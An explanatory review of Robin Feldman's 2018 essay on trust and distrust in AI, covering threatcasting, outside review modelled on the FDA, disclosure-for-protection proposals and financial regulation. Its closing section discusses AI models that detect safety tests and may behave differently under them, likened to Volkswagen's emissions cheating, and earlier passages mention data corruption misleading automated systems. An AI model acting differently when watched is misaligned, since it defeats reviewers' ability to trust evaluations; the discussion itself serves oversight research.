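# Robin Feldman's "Artificial Intelligence: The Importance of Trust & Distrust"

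## What is the essay, and what danger does it start from?

*Artificial Intelligence: The Importance of Trust & Distrust* (2018) is a short essay by Robin Feldman, an American law professor, about how the law should get ready for a society full of AI. Feldman thinks that people will need enough trust to use AI systems and enough distrust to stay safe around them, and in the abstract she says this matters particularly "if we want to avoid societal unrest and upheaval". (Trust here means a willingness to rely on a system or an institution without checking each result oneself. Distrust is the wariness that makes people hold back, or ask for checks first. Either can be a mistake.)

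The essay first circulated as Research Paper No. 268 of UC Hastings, Feldman's law school, which is now called UC Law San Francisco. It was online by 14 March 2018, when a law blogger reproduced the abstract in *Legal Automation* (2018). The *Green Bag*, a law journal that favors short, readable pieces, published it the same year. In 2019 *The Judges' Book* published a piece by Feldman with nearly the same title, *Technology Law: Artificial Intelligence: Trust and Distrust* (2019).

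Feldman is best known for her work on patents and drug markets. Her books include *Rethinking Patent Law* and *Drug Wars*, which is about how drug companies keep cheaper generics off the market. She also directs her school's AI Law & Innovation Institute, and she wrote in *AI Versus IP* (Feldman, 2025) that she had first published on AI more than 20 years earlier.

In the abstract, Feldman expects AI to spread very fast and worries that people will greet it with "irrational exuberance", discover that it can't do what they hoped, and suddenly lose confidence in it. Too much trust now can therefore lead to too much distrust later. A useful name for the goal is warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system actually is. Feldman adds that people will have to learn to "tolerate the ambiguity" between the extremes, which is fair, since nobody knows quite how much trust a new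 technology warrants.

### Systems that nobody can look inside

Matching trust to reliability is hard when the system is a black box, meaning that its users, and often its makers, can't follow how it gets from input to output. Some systems are too complex to understand. A deep neural network computes its answers with a vast number of numerical weights, and an engineer can print out every one without learning why the network turned down a loan. Other programs are simple enough for a person to follow, but their owners keep them secret.

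Secrecy was already causing trouble in American courts when Feldman wrote. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a criminal defence lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City describes the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to running away from a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's permission. COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, ranked Loomis "high risk", and he got six years. Loomis argued that the score counted against him for being male and that using it to sentence him violated his constitutional rights. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, refused to reveal how the program weighs sex. When the article appeared, the US Supreme Court was deciding whether to hear the case, and it declined later that month. The lawyer regularly saw defendants go without information they could have used in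 cross-examination because it was a trade secret.

Black boxes are a particular problem for the law because, when someone challenges an official decision, a court asks for the reasons and lets the losing side dispute them. In an abstract posted alongside Feldman's, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale holds that due process and appeals depend on explanation "from persons, for persons". If no person can explain the decision, or the only people who could refuse to, the losing side has no reasons to dispute. The law can then exclude the system, require its workings to be disclosed, or find some other good reason for people to rely on it.

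Feldman mostly wants to find another basis for trust. In a separate 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Space*, Feldman, Aldana and Kara Stein grant that black-box AI gives many people "a shiver of discomfort", but reply that patients have always trusted treatments they don't fully understand. The matter is still unsettled. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) is a working paper on much the same problem of how regulators, auditors and ordinary users can learn enough about a model to judge whether it deserves their trust.

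### How threatcasting works

The danger in Feldman's essay comes from a military exercise, which is unusual for a law article. According to the page of UC Law SF's *AI Law & Innovation Institute*, the essay grew out of a threatcasting exercise of the Army Cyber Institute, the US Army's cyber warfare think tank at West Point. In threatcasting workshops, mixed groups imagine threats about ten years ahead and then work back to what could prevent them.

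It isn't clear which workshop this was. Feldman's CV, on UC Law SF's *Robin Feldman* page, lists a session on "weaponization of data" in 2018, while the author biography on Google Play's *Robin Feldman* page dates the exercise to 2017. The earlier date fits better with an abstract that was online by mid-March 2018. She isn't named in the participant lists for the August 2016 and May 2017 workshops, but the 2017 list ends with "And many others". The reports on those two workshops are still the best guide to what such an exercise involves.

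Johnson, in *A Widening Attack Plain*, describes the 2016 workshop, for which twenty-five people from government, the military, universities and industry met at West Point for two days. It went roughly like this:

1. Experts briefed the room. They covered seven areas, among them technology, economics and social science. One of them was a psychologist, Steven Neuberg, who spoke about how people detect threats, including the habits that keep them away from disease.
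2. Small groups picked out what seemed important in the briefings and shared it with everyone else.
3. Each group filled in a workbook to invent "a person in a place with a problem" in 2026. The briefings guided the story, along with some rolls of the dice.
4. The groups then "backcast", going back from the imagined event to the present. On the way they marked gates, which are things the Army could control, and flags, which are developments it could not control but that might matter a great deal.
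5. Afterwards the organisers laid all the stories side by side and looked for threats that kept turning up.

The stories are deliberately specific. Johnson and Vanatta's *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2019) opens like a thriller. A programmer of AI trading bots at Goldman Sachs is on the train into London, and a man with a lion tattoo stops her to show her a video. A planner can work backwards from a particular programmer with a particular problem, but not from a general statement like "AI might be insecure."

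One of the threats that emerged in 2016 was what Johnson's report calls a "War on Reality", or the weaponization of data, the same phrase that Feldman's CV uses for her session. Automated systems act on a model of the world built from data, so an attacker who can falsify the data can misdirect a system that is still working as its designers intended. The more the system does without human help, the faster false data leads to physical events. Johnson also argues that the drive for efficiency makes this easier, because an attacker who knows what a system is optimizing for knows what false data to feed it.

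The 2017 workshop, described in *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), came closer to medicine. Its 47 participants produced 22 imagined futures. In one of these, "A Hole in the Heart", babies are dying across Nigeria. AI doctors diagnose sickle cell disease in every case, and none of the treatments work. The mother of one of the dead children learns that the AI doctors everybody trusted were never as good as people believed. The problem in this story is too much trust in AI, while in Feldman's scenario it is too little.

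### A health emergency that starts in the data

In Feldman's scenario, as UC Law SF summarises it, a public health emergency arises out of Asia, disrupts the US health care system and creates distrust of government information. Parts of the US population turn to other sources that are "not uniformly reliable or of the best intentions". The emergency was caused by corrupted data, and there is no virus.

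As an illustration (the details are not Feldman's), suppose health agencies use software to watch symptom reports and test results for signs of an outbreak, and somebody slips false reports from a few Asian cities into the data. The software flags a new disease. American hospitals postpone operations to clear beds, and people with ordinary coughs fill the emergency rooms. This disruption does harm even though the disease doesn't exist. Officials then find the error and announce it. But people have reason to doubt them, because officials covering up an outbreak would also say there was never any disease, and these same officials were warning about it a week ago.

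The false records and the public's loss of trust are separate problems, and better engineering only deals with the first. Technicians can find and delete the records, but they can't do much about a public that has stopped believing the health agency, because that public won't believe the agency when it announces that the data are clean. Feldman wants to address this distrust through outside review, in which industry or public bodies independent of the AI systems examine them. People would presumably need to trust those bodies before an emergency, since trust is hard to build during one.

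Someone may also be trying to make the distrust worse. A later report from the Threatcasting Lab (2020), the Arizona State University group that runs the workshops with the Army, predicts that adversaries will use catastrophic events to "inspire mistrust in traditional organizations and governments". This fits Feldman's point about sources with bad intentions. It also fits her later *Robin's Rules of Order for AI*, where she worries less about rogue robots than about "rogue humans (or rogue nations) wreaking havoc with AI tools today". The AI in her scenario has no aims of its own, but people rely on it and bad data can turn it against them.

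### Did Feldman predict COVID-19?

UC Law SF points out that the essay appeared 18 months before COVID-19 emerged in China. That is accurate and, if anything, understates the gap, since the abstract was online about 21 months before the first known cases in December 2019.

Much of the scenario matches the pandemic too. The emergency came from Asia, it disrupted American health care, and many Americans stopped believing what the government told them and went elsewhere for information. *Regaining Trust*, an analysis from the security trade outlet OODA Loop, describes communication about science and public health as one of the pandemic's "fundamental failings". Trade commentary is weak evidence, but few people who lived through 2020 would dispute this general account.

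The cause doesn't match at all, as UC Law SF acknowledges in a parenthesis. The mismatch deserves more attention than that, because the cause is the part of the scenario that involves AI. COVID-19 was a virus and would have spread just the same if independent experts had inspected every AI system. So the pandemic can support Feldman's expectations about how frightened people behave, but it has almost no bearing on whether corrupted data is likely to cause such fear.

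It is also unclear how much credit a scenario should get for coming true. Forecasts are useful when they include a probability and a date, so that someone can later count the misses as well as the hits. Threatcasting doesn't produce such forecasts, and its practitioners don't claim it does. "No single future is correct," Johnson writes of the 2016 stories, whose value is supposed to lie in the whole collection. Vanatta (2017) opens *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action* with a single tweet that ends the world as we know it, and concedes that this sounds "highly implausible".

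The collection of such scenarios is large. The ABA Journal's *Experts 'threatcast' potential cybersecurity risks in 2027* mentions an American astronaut trapped on the International Space Station during a dispute on the ground. A colonel at the Army Cyber Institute talked to CBS News about hijacking a personal-care robot to harm its owner. Nobody goes back to check how these predictions turned out. If workshops produce dozens of scenarios and people remember the one that resembles the news, the resemblance is weak evidence that the method can predict events. An outbreak from Asia was also a plausible guess in 2018, since SARS had come out of China only fifteen years before. Detail makes the problem worse because each addition makes a story more vivid but less probable, and in Feldman's case the most distinctive detail, the corrupted data, is the one that didn't happen.

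Feldman's surviving claim is that if a health emergency disrupts the country, some people will stop believing official information and turn to worse sources. COVID-19 tested this claim, and it held up well. Feldman treats the emergency as the cause of the distrust, but this may be only partly right. In *Trust in Biomedical Research, Public Health and Healthcare*, Poste (2026) treats the loss of trust in health as part of a much wider erosion of trust in institutions, governance, expertise and evidence. On that view, much of the distrust may have existed before the emergency brought it out.

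Even so, the pandemic was in one respect an easier case than Feldman's. Officials' main message in 2020, that a dangerous virus was spreading, was true, and many people still didn't believe it. In an emergency that began with corrupted data, the official numbers would be wrong, and people would have good reason to doubt them.

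## What does the essay say the law should do?

Feldman mainly argues that the law has to manage what people expect of AI as well as what AI does. Suppose a program that reads X-rays finds 95 of every 100 tumors, but patients believe it finds them all. They will feel betrayed by the five misses. Improving the program would narrow the gap between what patients expect and what they get, but so would telling them how many tumors the current program misses.

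Set out in steps, the argument of the abstract in *Legal Automation* goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon be part of almost everything people do, so nobody will be able to avoid deciding how far to rely on it.
2. People who trust it too little will miss out on what it can do for them.
3. People who trust it blindly will lose confidence when it disappoints them, and if enough of them do, there may be unrest.
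4. The right amount of trust lies somewhere in between, and nobody knows exactly where.
5. Society, and with it the legal system, can influence both how AI enters daily life and what people expect of it.
6. So the law should manage both.

The economist Preston McAfee also expected confidence in AI to collapse. He spoke at a November 2018 hearing of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, where Feldman was a panelist. In the transcript, FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), he calls the AI market of the day "snake oil" and expects many companies to conclude that they wasted their money. He was drawing on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which enthusiasm for a technology peaks, sinks into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers. Feldman agreed with him that data can mislead people as well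 as computers. She said that if you tell people there is a sophisticated algorithm behind some data, "they'll follow you off a cliff".

The hype cycle is a consultant's rule of thumb, so McAfee's agreement adds only a little to Feldman's case. He also expected confidence to recover, after which AI would affect everybody's life. If confidence recovers by itself, the law can mostly leave it alone. Feldman's argument holds only if the loss of confidence does serious harm before the recovery, which is why the health emergency matters to her.

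### Outside review

In her abstract, Feldman promises three general principles for the law of AI but doesn't name them. UC Law SF's summary of the essay quotes one proposal, presumably one of the three: "AI systems should be subject to review entirely outside the system itself". The other two appear in neither the abstract nor the summary, and picking them from her later work would be guesswork.

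Feldman's example is the interchangeable biologic, a kind of medicine. An ordinary citizen may never understand the manufacturing process well enough to believe that the medicine is safe. "Nevertheless, I might trust the FDA," she writes, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States.

The example is a good one because the medicine really is hard to judge. Companies make biologics, such as insulin, from living cells, and a rival can't copy them as exactly as it can copy aspirin. It can only make something very close, a "biosimilar". An interchangeable biologic is a biosimilar that has met a further standard, and pharmacists can generally substitute it for the original without going back to the doctor. The law sets three tests, according to Duke-Margolis' *Revisiting Interchangeability to Realize the Benefit of Biosimilars*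 (2021):

- The product must be highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences.
- The FDA must be able to expect the same clinical result in any given patient.
- If patients take it more than once, switching between the two products must be no riskier than staying on the original.

Checking all this takes laboratories, patient data and statisticians. Citizens only have to judge whether the FDA does it honestly and well, which is still hard, but they can look at the agency's record and what its critics say.

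When Feldman wrote, the example was partly hypothetical. The FDA didn't approve its first interchangeable biosimilar, an insulin, until 2021. It has since changed its mind about the evidence it needs. In November 2025, according to the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market think tank, the agency announced that it would stop routinely asking for studies of switching, two years after its own analysis had found no added risk. Few patients collecting insulin will have heard of the old studies or of the new policy. For Feldman's purposes that's fine, and even the point: the agency can revise its checks as evidence comes in, and the public's trust carries over. (It would carry over to a bad revision too.)

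Feldman calls outside review essential for "adequate trust and distrust". Some systems have to fail, because a reviewer who approves everything doesn't help people know which ones to distrust. But a label can also create distrust that a product doesn't deserve. Paragon argues that two grades, approved and interchangeable, let the makers of brand-name drugs cast doubt on the safety of biosimilars in the lower grade. A regulator that gave some AI systems a special label might likewise scare people away from others that work well.

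Some of the best evidence for outside review came from Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who also spoke at the FTC hearing that day. She had tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Overall they were right 88% to 94% of the time on her photographs, but for some dark-skinned women the error rate was as high as 47%, about what chance would produce. She sent the companies her results, and all of them released new versions. When she tested these, she found that they had improved, but by less than the companies said.

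She didn't need to look inside any of these programs, so outside review can work on a black box. But she knew the right answer for every photograph, while someone reviewing a loan program never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. That reviewer will want the company's data and internal tests, which the company may refuse to hand over.

This is one reason it matters whether an industry body or a public one does the reviewing. Feldman leaves that choice open, and she still did years later in *Robin's Rules of Order for AI*, which calls for ways to verify the source of online content and how far AI has altered it. Her models there range from the Good Housekeeping seal, a magazine's mark of approval for products, to the FDA. A magazine can only test what companies sell or choose to show it, while Congress can give a public agency the power to demand records and keep a product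 off the market.

### Protection in return for openness

Feldman says in the paper's abstract that her principles should underlie property law as well as regulation. Property law matters to trust because the rules on who owns an invention affect whether a company does better by revealing how its system works or by hiding it.

*Competition at the Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a chapter Feldman wrote with Nick Thieme for Edward Elgar's *Competition Law for the Digital Economy*, gives a clearer picture of what such a property regime could look like. The chapter proposes a bargain that neither the abstract nor the summary of the 2018 essay mentions, so the bargain shouldn't be taken for the essay's unnamed principles.

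Feldman starts from the view that patents suit AI badly. A patent lets an inventor stop everyone else from using an invention for 20 years in return for explaining it to the public. She told the FTC that people who patent software have to disclose the outcome but hardly anything about how they reached it, so the public doesn't get the explanation it is owed. She also said that 20 years is "an eternity in the AI field", and doubted that one company should own results that a program derived from the decisions of many people.

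The 20-year patent term harms rivals mainly when the patent is broad. If a lending program is out of date after three years, a patent on that exact program does them little harm. But if the patent covers using machine learning on bank records to set the terms of a loan, every later and better program that does this infringes it too. Weak disclosure makes such broad patents more likely, since someone who only has to describe an outcome can try to claim every way of reaching it. McAfee joked at the hearing about taking something 20 or 30 years old, adding "a little box" marked AI and calling it new. Thomas Krause also objects to the 20-year term. In a submission reported by MLex, a regulatory news service, he calls two decades of exclusivity "indefensible" in the AI era and wants patent terms to follow investment needs and innovation cycles.

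Feldman and Thieme propose a different bargain. According to UC Law SF's summary, a company would get a shorter period of protection for works its AI generates and, in exchange, would be open with a regulator. The protection would operate through the regulator's power to approve products. They take part of this idea from data exclusivity, a rule for medicines.

A company with a new drug gives the FDA the results of its clinical trials. A rival that wants to sell a copy would normally rely on those results, because repeating the trials is slow and expensive. Data exclusivity prevents this for five years for most new chemical drugs and twelve years for biologics. The first company doesn't have to sue, because the FDA won't approve the copy during that period, but a rival that pays for its own trials can still enter the market.

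### How the exchange might work for a loan system

According to UC Law SF's summary of the chapter, the public will want somebody "to look under the hood" in some cases, including loan decisions. Suppose a company's AI has analyzed millions of past loans and produced a new method for deciding who should get one. The details below, including the five years, are only an illustration.

1. The company gives a regulator the method, the data behind it and its own test results. Rivals and loan applicants see none of this.
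2. The regulator runs its own tests. It might take a thousand old applications, change nothing but the applicant's sex, and see how many decisions change.
3. If the system passes, the regulator approves it. For five years it turns away any rival that tries to win approval on the strength of the first company's file. A rival with its own data and tests can apply whenever it likes.
4. After five years, rivals can rely on the file too.

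The exchange compares with the existing kinds of protection like this:

| | Trade secret | Patent | Feldman and Thieme's exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns how the system works | Nobody outside the company | Anyone who reads the patent, though for software there is little in it | The regulator |
| How long protection lasts | As long as the secret does | 20 years | Less than a patent |
| What stops a copier | A lawsuit | A lawsuit | The regulator withholds approval |

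An applicant whom the system turns down still doesn't find out why, only that somebody with the power to reject the system has examined it. The exchange would have given the same limited help to Eric Loomis, the defendant who wanted to know how COMPAS weighed his sex. Northpointe would have had to show this to a regulator, but not necessarily to Loomis. This arrangement fits the essay's example of citizens who trust the FDA without understanding the drug, but it doesn't give anyone reasons they could dispute in court.

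The bargain also depends on companies needing approval. Data exclusivity is valuable because nobody can sell a new drug without the FDA's permission. American lenders have to obey laws against discrimination, but no federal agency has to approve a lending program before a bank uses it. A competitor could therefore copy the program and start lending, and the first company would have disclosed its secrets without gaining any protection. For this kind of property regime to work, Congress would first have to create a regulatory regime that requires approval.

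Approval also costs money, which is hardest on small companies. At the FTC hearing, the law professor Nicolas Petit warned that AI rules resembling those for medicines would favor big firms. Feldman mentioned a start-up that was looking for non-addictive painkillers and had to spend about $10,000 to train one decent AI agent. She described costs like these as a barrier for young companies. Preparing a file for a regulator would add to them.

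The public may also get less at the end of the period than it does with medicines. Patients then get cheap copies of a drug that works as well as ever, but a lending method from five years ago may be nearly useless. McAfee pointed out that the numbers in an AI system "change all the time". Most of the public's benefit would therefore have to come from the inspection, and a single inspection at the start would be of little use if the company kept changing the system.

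Nobody has settled how long the protection should last, even for medicines. *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2026), a note in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, argues for adjusting a drug's exclusivity to how much AI improved the efficiency of developing it. The reasoning is that exclusivity compensates companies for cost and risk, so they need less of it when AI reduces both. By that standard, a lending method that an AI worked out over a weekend deserves hardly any protection. But Feldman and Thieme also want protection to encourage disclosure, and a company won't reveal a valuable secret in return for little protection just because the secret was easy to discover.

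## Can trust in medicine and finance be a model for trust in AI?

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieves pain until the pharmacologist John Vane did in 1971. Psychiatrists still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Patients took both drugs anyway, and many benefited. Feldman and Aldana, writing with Kara Stein, base their 2019 health care article on this kind of trust in treatments that nobody can fully explain. In the abstract, they call medicine itself a black box and propose that "the pathways we use to place our trust in medicine" can be models for learning to trust AI.

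The comparison with medicine is a good answer to anyone who thinks people should never rely on a system they can't understand, because that rule would also exclude lithium, which works in ways no one fully understands. But patients have also trusted treatments that killed them, so the comparison only helps if the pathways to trust steer people towards treatments that work and away from those that don't.

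The abstract doesn't list the pathways. For a patient starting on lithium, they would presumably include these:

- Researchers have compared patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. A trial like this can show that a drug works without showing how.
- The FDA has examined the evidence and could have kept the drug off the market.
- A doctor with a duty to the patient has chosen the drug, and orders blood tests to check that the dose is safe.
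- An insurer has agreed to pay for it, which it might not do if the drug seemed useless.
- Many other people have taken it for years, and their doctors can report side effects.

Trials are the easiest to apply to AI. A hospital can run a program on old X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is now certain, and count the mistakes. Doctors can keep their usual role when AI is used in the clinic, but elsewhere there is often nobody to fill that role. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of big technology companies, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense for when the FDA hasn't been strict enough, and finds little like this in AI.

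AI Now also distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people it is used on. A patient can refuse lithium, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software and may not know it exists, so it hardly matters whether she trusts it enough to use it.

Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, proposes disclosure as a partial remedy for medical algorithms, so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them alongside the FDA. Feldman could go further and argue that lawmakers and courts, who helped create doctors' duties to patients, could give banks a comparable duty to loan applicants. None of these writers makes that argument.

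*Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects on more philosophical grounds that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because AI can't be trustworthy. Feldman can accept this with little damage to her argument, because in her example of the biologic, the citizen trusts the FDA, which consists of people who can keep or break their word.

### Standards for the data and the buyer

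According to the AI Law & Innovation Institute, the health care article also proposes that a government body could set standards for AI. The standards would cover the data that go into a system and the motives of whoever deploys it, and meeting them would not require examining the system's internal workings.

One standard would require a record of each dataset's purpose, intended use, potential misuse and any ethical or legal concerns. Such a record could matter when officials use a tool for something other than its intended purpose. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, describe officials using digital tools to decide which detainees to release, although the tools were meant to identify those who would need extra support after release. A finding that someone will struggle outside, which was meant to get him help, can then keep him locked up. A written statement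 of purpose wouldn't prevent this, but his lawyer could cite it when challenging the decision.

The record could also include what the data measure. Dwork, a computer scientist, and Minow, a law professor, note that developers use re-arrest as a stand-in for committing another crime. Police don't catch everyone who reoffends, and some people they arrest are innocent, so a program that predicts re-arrest very well can still predict reoffending poorly.

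Another standard would require information to be accurate and complete, and would set rules for archiving it. This standard is the closest match for the 2018 essay's emergency, which begins with corrupted data. An agency that keeps dated copies of its records can work out when the false reports arrived and what the data looked like before. It can then show outsiders the evidence instead of asking a frightened public to take its word.

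The remaining standard deals with conflicts between saving money and caring for patients or consumers. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends when to send patients home. If the hospital gets a fixed payment for each patient, it saves money by shortening stays, so it has little reason to complain if the program is slightly too optimistic. Dwork and Minow borrow the political theorist Russell Hardin's idea that trust is "encapsulated interest", meaning that people trust someone when they think that person's interests include their own. On this view, a patient could know that the discharge program is very accurate and still distrust it because she knows the hospital bought it to save money.

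### Finance, where nobody may have meant any harm

Finance is messier than medicine, where there is usually a product to examine and a patient to protect. In *AI Governance in the Financial Industry* (2022), Feldman and Stein note that American law generally places duties on individuals or on entities such as companies. They argue that AI is a capacity these individuals and entities acquire, like a superhero's power of flight, and not an individual or entity itself.

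The distinction matters in practice because much of securities law depends on *scienter*, which roughly means an intent to deceive. For example, a trading program might learn by trial and error to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept. Other traders react to the fake demand, and the program profits. A human who did this deliberately could go to prison. But the program has no intent, and its owner may not have known what it was doing, so a law that requires intent may not apply to either. Feldman and Stein add that regulators often decide whom to watch by size or sophistication, which doesn't suit AI either.

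They propose "touchpoint regulation", which has three parts. According to the AI Law & Innovation Institute, these are:

- *Touchpoints*, the places where AI most tangibly meets the wider financial system. The moment when a program's order reaches a stock exchange would be an obvious one.
- *Types of evil*: "the evil you planned", "the evil you could have predicted" and harms that nobody could have predicted.
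- *Types of players*: the users of AI, its creators and the intermediaries between them.

One of the incidents they cite, Twitter's "Hash Crash" of April 2013, shows why the law would need to look at harms and players together. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Automated trading systems reacted to the news, and US stocks lost more than $100 billion in value within minutes, then quickly recovered. For the hackers, the false report was planned. A company selling software that trades on tweets could have predicted that somebody would post a fake one. A retired teacher whose shares were sold automatically at the bottom could hardly have predicted any of it. (Sorting them this way is an illustration, and the article may divide them differently.)

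The Hash Crash was also a small, real version of Feldman's 2018 scenario, with false data, an expensive reaction and no emergency. It ended quickly, at least in part because the Associated Press and the White House denied the story and traders believed them.

An obvious weakness of the scheme is that everyone who causes harm will want to call it unpredictable. Feldman and Stein could reply that this excuse stops being credible once the same kind of harm has happened before. After April 2013, nobody who built software to trade on tweets could claim to be surprised by a fake one. That is a decent reply for harms that recur, but it doesn't help the people hurt the first time.

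### Where drug approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of how the FDA regulates drugs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) asks whether the FDA's approach, which he calls approval regulation, could work for the most capable AI models. Under this approach, a regulator makes a company run experiments on a product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. He finds that this works for drugs because of several conditions that AI may not meet.

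A regulator has to know what counts as one product. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so statisticians can pool their results. AI models are much less uniform. Developers can cheaply adapt a large model by training a small set of extra weights, a method called low-rank adaptation, and it is unclear which adaptations should count as new products. Counting them all would leave the regulator with far too many to inspect properly, while counting only a few may mean that a dangerous one is never inspected.

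The regulator also has to know what might go wrong. Doctors have known for a long time that drugs can damage the liver. They can detect the damage in a blood test, count the cases and estimate how likely the next one is. Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance to show what is missing for AI:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Y_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of harmful incidents up to time $t$, $Y_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th incident, and $X(t)$ is the total cost. An insurer can estimate both the number and the cost of hurricanes from the many that have already happened. There are no past cases from which to estimate the cost of an AI system taking over a power grid. The sum also leaves out any kinds of incident that nobody has thought of.

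Finally, the regulator has to see what companies are doing. It is hard to develop and sell a new drug in secret, but a small laboratory might adapt a powerful model without anyone noticing. And while a drug that fails its trials is shelved, somebody could steal a failed model and run it.

Feldman's best reply is that Carpenter is writing about frontier models and catastrophes, while her own examples are mostly narrower. A program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications is a recognizable product, and its mistakes are easier to list. AI Now supports her, finding that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications and poorly to the general-purpose "base" models underneath, since nobody can test a model for every use people will find for it. For base models, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system.

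Feldman's two articles could therefore apply to different kinds of AI. Medicine would be the comparison for a program that finds tumors, and finance the comparison for a base model on which a hundred companies have built products. Neither abstract proposes this division, but it makes better sense of the comparisons than applying both to everything called AI.

Carpenter's remedy for unknown harms is surprisingly close to threatcasting, the method behind Feldman's essay. He recommends "speculative pathology", in which people and machines "spin tales about what could go wrong", and he mentions war games and fiction as models. The purpose is to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter sensibly warns that a story in which the world ends doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

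### What the FDA's history does and doesn't teach

The trust that Feldman uses as a model took a long time to build, and AI Now tells the FDA's history largely as a series of scandals. In 1906, after journalists exposed dangerous ingredients in medicines, Congress passed a law on labeling. In 1938, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide, a remedy for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. The FDA had refused to approve thalidomide when other countries allowed it, which greatly improved the agency's reputation.

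It would be grim to wait for a disaster like sulfanilamide before regulating AI. Carpenter suggests that regulators start more gently by requiring developers to register their models and report problems, then use what they learn to decide on stricter rules. He expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer institutions have grown up around them.

AI Now cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, for the view that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. This complicates the health care article, because medicine was once more of a black box than it is now, and review helped to open it. A 2007 law went further and required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. Feldman and Thieme's exchange of openness for protection requires less public disclosure than that law unless the regulator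 publishes some of what it learns.

The lesson about effectiveness suits Feldman's argument better. AI Now complains that AI policymakers concentrate on harm and seldom ask whether a system does any good. Requiring companies to prove the benefits they advertise would directly address the "irrational exuberance" mentioned in her 2018 abstract, because it would counter exaggerated claims before the public relied on them.

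Other parts of the FDA are harder to copy or not worth copying. Its veto over new drugs has no equivalent for AI in general, and AI Now observes that fines are often just another expense for large technology companies. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees to pay for its reviews, which AI Now thinks also gives the companies leverage over the agency. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI.

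### Who trusts the reviewer?

Dwork and Minow argue that if people don't trust the outside monitors, outside review won't build trust, however good it is, and disclosure may even feed misunderstandings. A citizen who can't judge a medicine can trust the FDA's judgment of it, but one who also distrusts the FDA would need somebody to vouch for the agency, and then somebody else to vouch for that person.

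This is especially awkward for Feldman, because the reviewer she takes as a model is the FDA, a federal health agency, and in her scenario people lose trust in government information. The FDA's reputation would therefore be least able to increase trust in AI during the emergency she worries about. AI Now notes that COVID-19 politicized decisions about medical products, and that some people responded by proposing to make the FDA an independent agency.

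The FDA's review of AI devices hasn't been enough to make people comfortable with medical AI. By September 2024 the agency had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans*, yet hesitancy about using medical AI routinely persisted and centered on trust. Review may still have helped, since the hesitancy might have been worse without it. In an October 2025 report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, specialists recommended expanding the FDA's oversight and developing better ways to measure whether these tools work in clinics, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025).

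Americans seem fairly open to such a regulator. In a January 2022 poll, which Anderljung and colleagues cite in a passage that AI Now reproduces, 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does with drugs. But the majority is narrow, the poll predates ChatGPT, and people can like the idea of a regulator while distrusting the one that exists.

Feldman's best reply to Dwork and Minow is their own example of X-rays. People once distrusted X-rays and demanded regulation. X-rays won widespread trust after the introduction of regulation, professional training and standards that took account of the health effects. So even if the public doesn't trust a reviewer at first, it can come to trust one whose work it can see, as it did with the FDA when the agency turned down thalidomide.

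Feldman's proposal allows for both public and private reviewers, and she could add that several independent reviewers would be safer than one. Someone who no longer trusts the FDA may still trust her own doctor. But the reviewers must actually be independent. Dwork and Minow describe how Facebook created a board to review its decisions on removing posts, but determines which cases the board sees.

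### A drug can't suspect that it is in a trial

Researchers testing a drug often hide from patients and their doctors who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because people who know may behave differently. The drug itself can't detect the trial, but an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and could change its behavior as a result. Some advanced models have said during safety tests that they suspected they were being tested.

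A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, but the reviewer can't easily tell. Carpenter's account of drug approval assumes that regulators can observe the results of experiments. With AI, they can observe the results without knowing whether they apply outside the laboratory. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, approval would create trust that the model didn't deserve.

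Feldman has two replies, although neither appears in her work on medicine or finance. The first is that many of the systems she discusses are too simple to form suspicions. For example, a program that calculates a credit score from an applicant's income and debts cannot detect whether the applicant is real. This reply applies to fewer systems as companies build more products on general-purpose models.

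The other reply is to check systems in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A regulator could likewise examine what a model does for real customers and collect reports of harm, as the FDA does for drugs.

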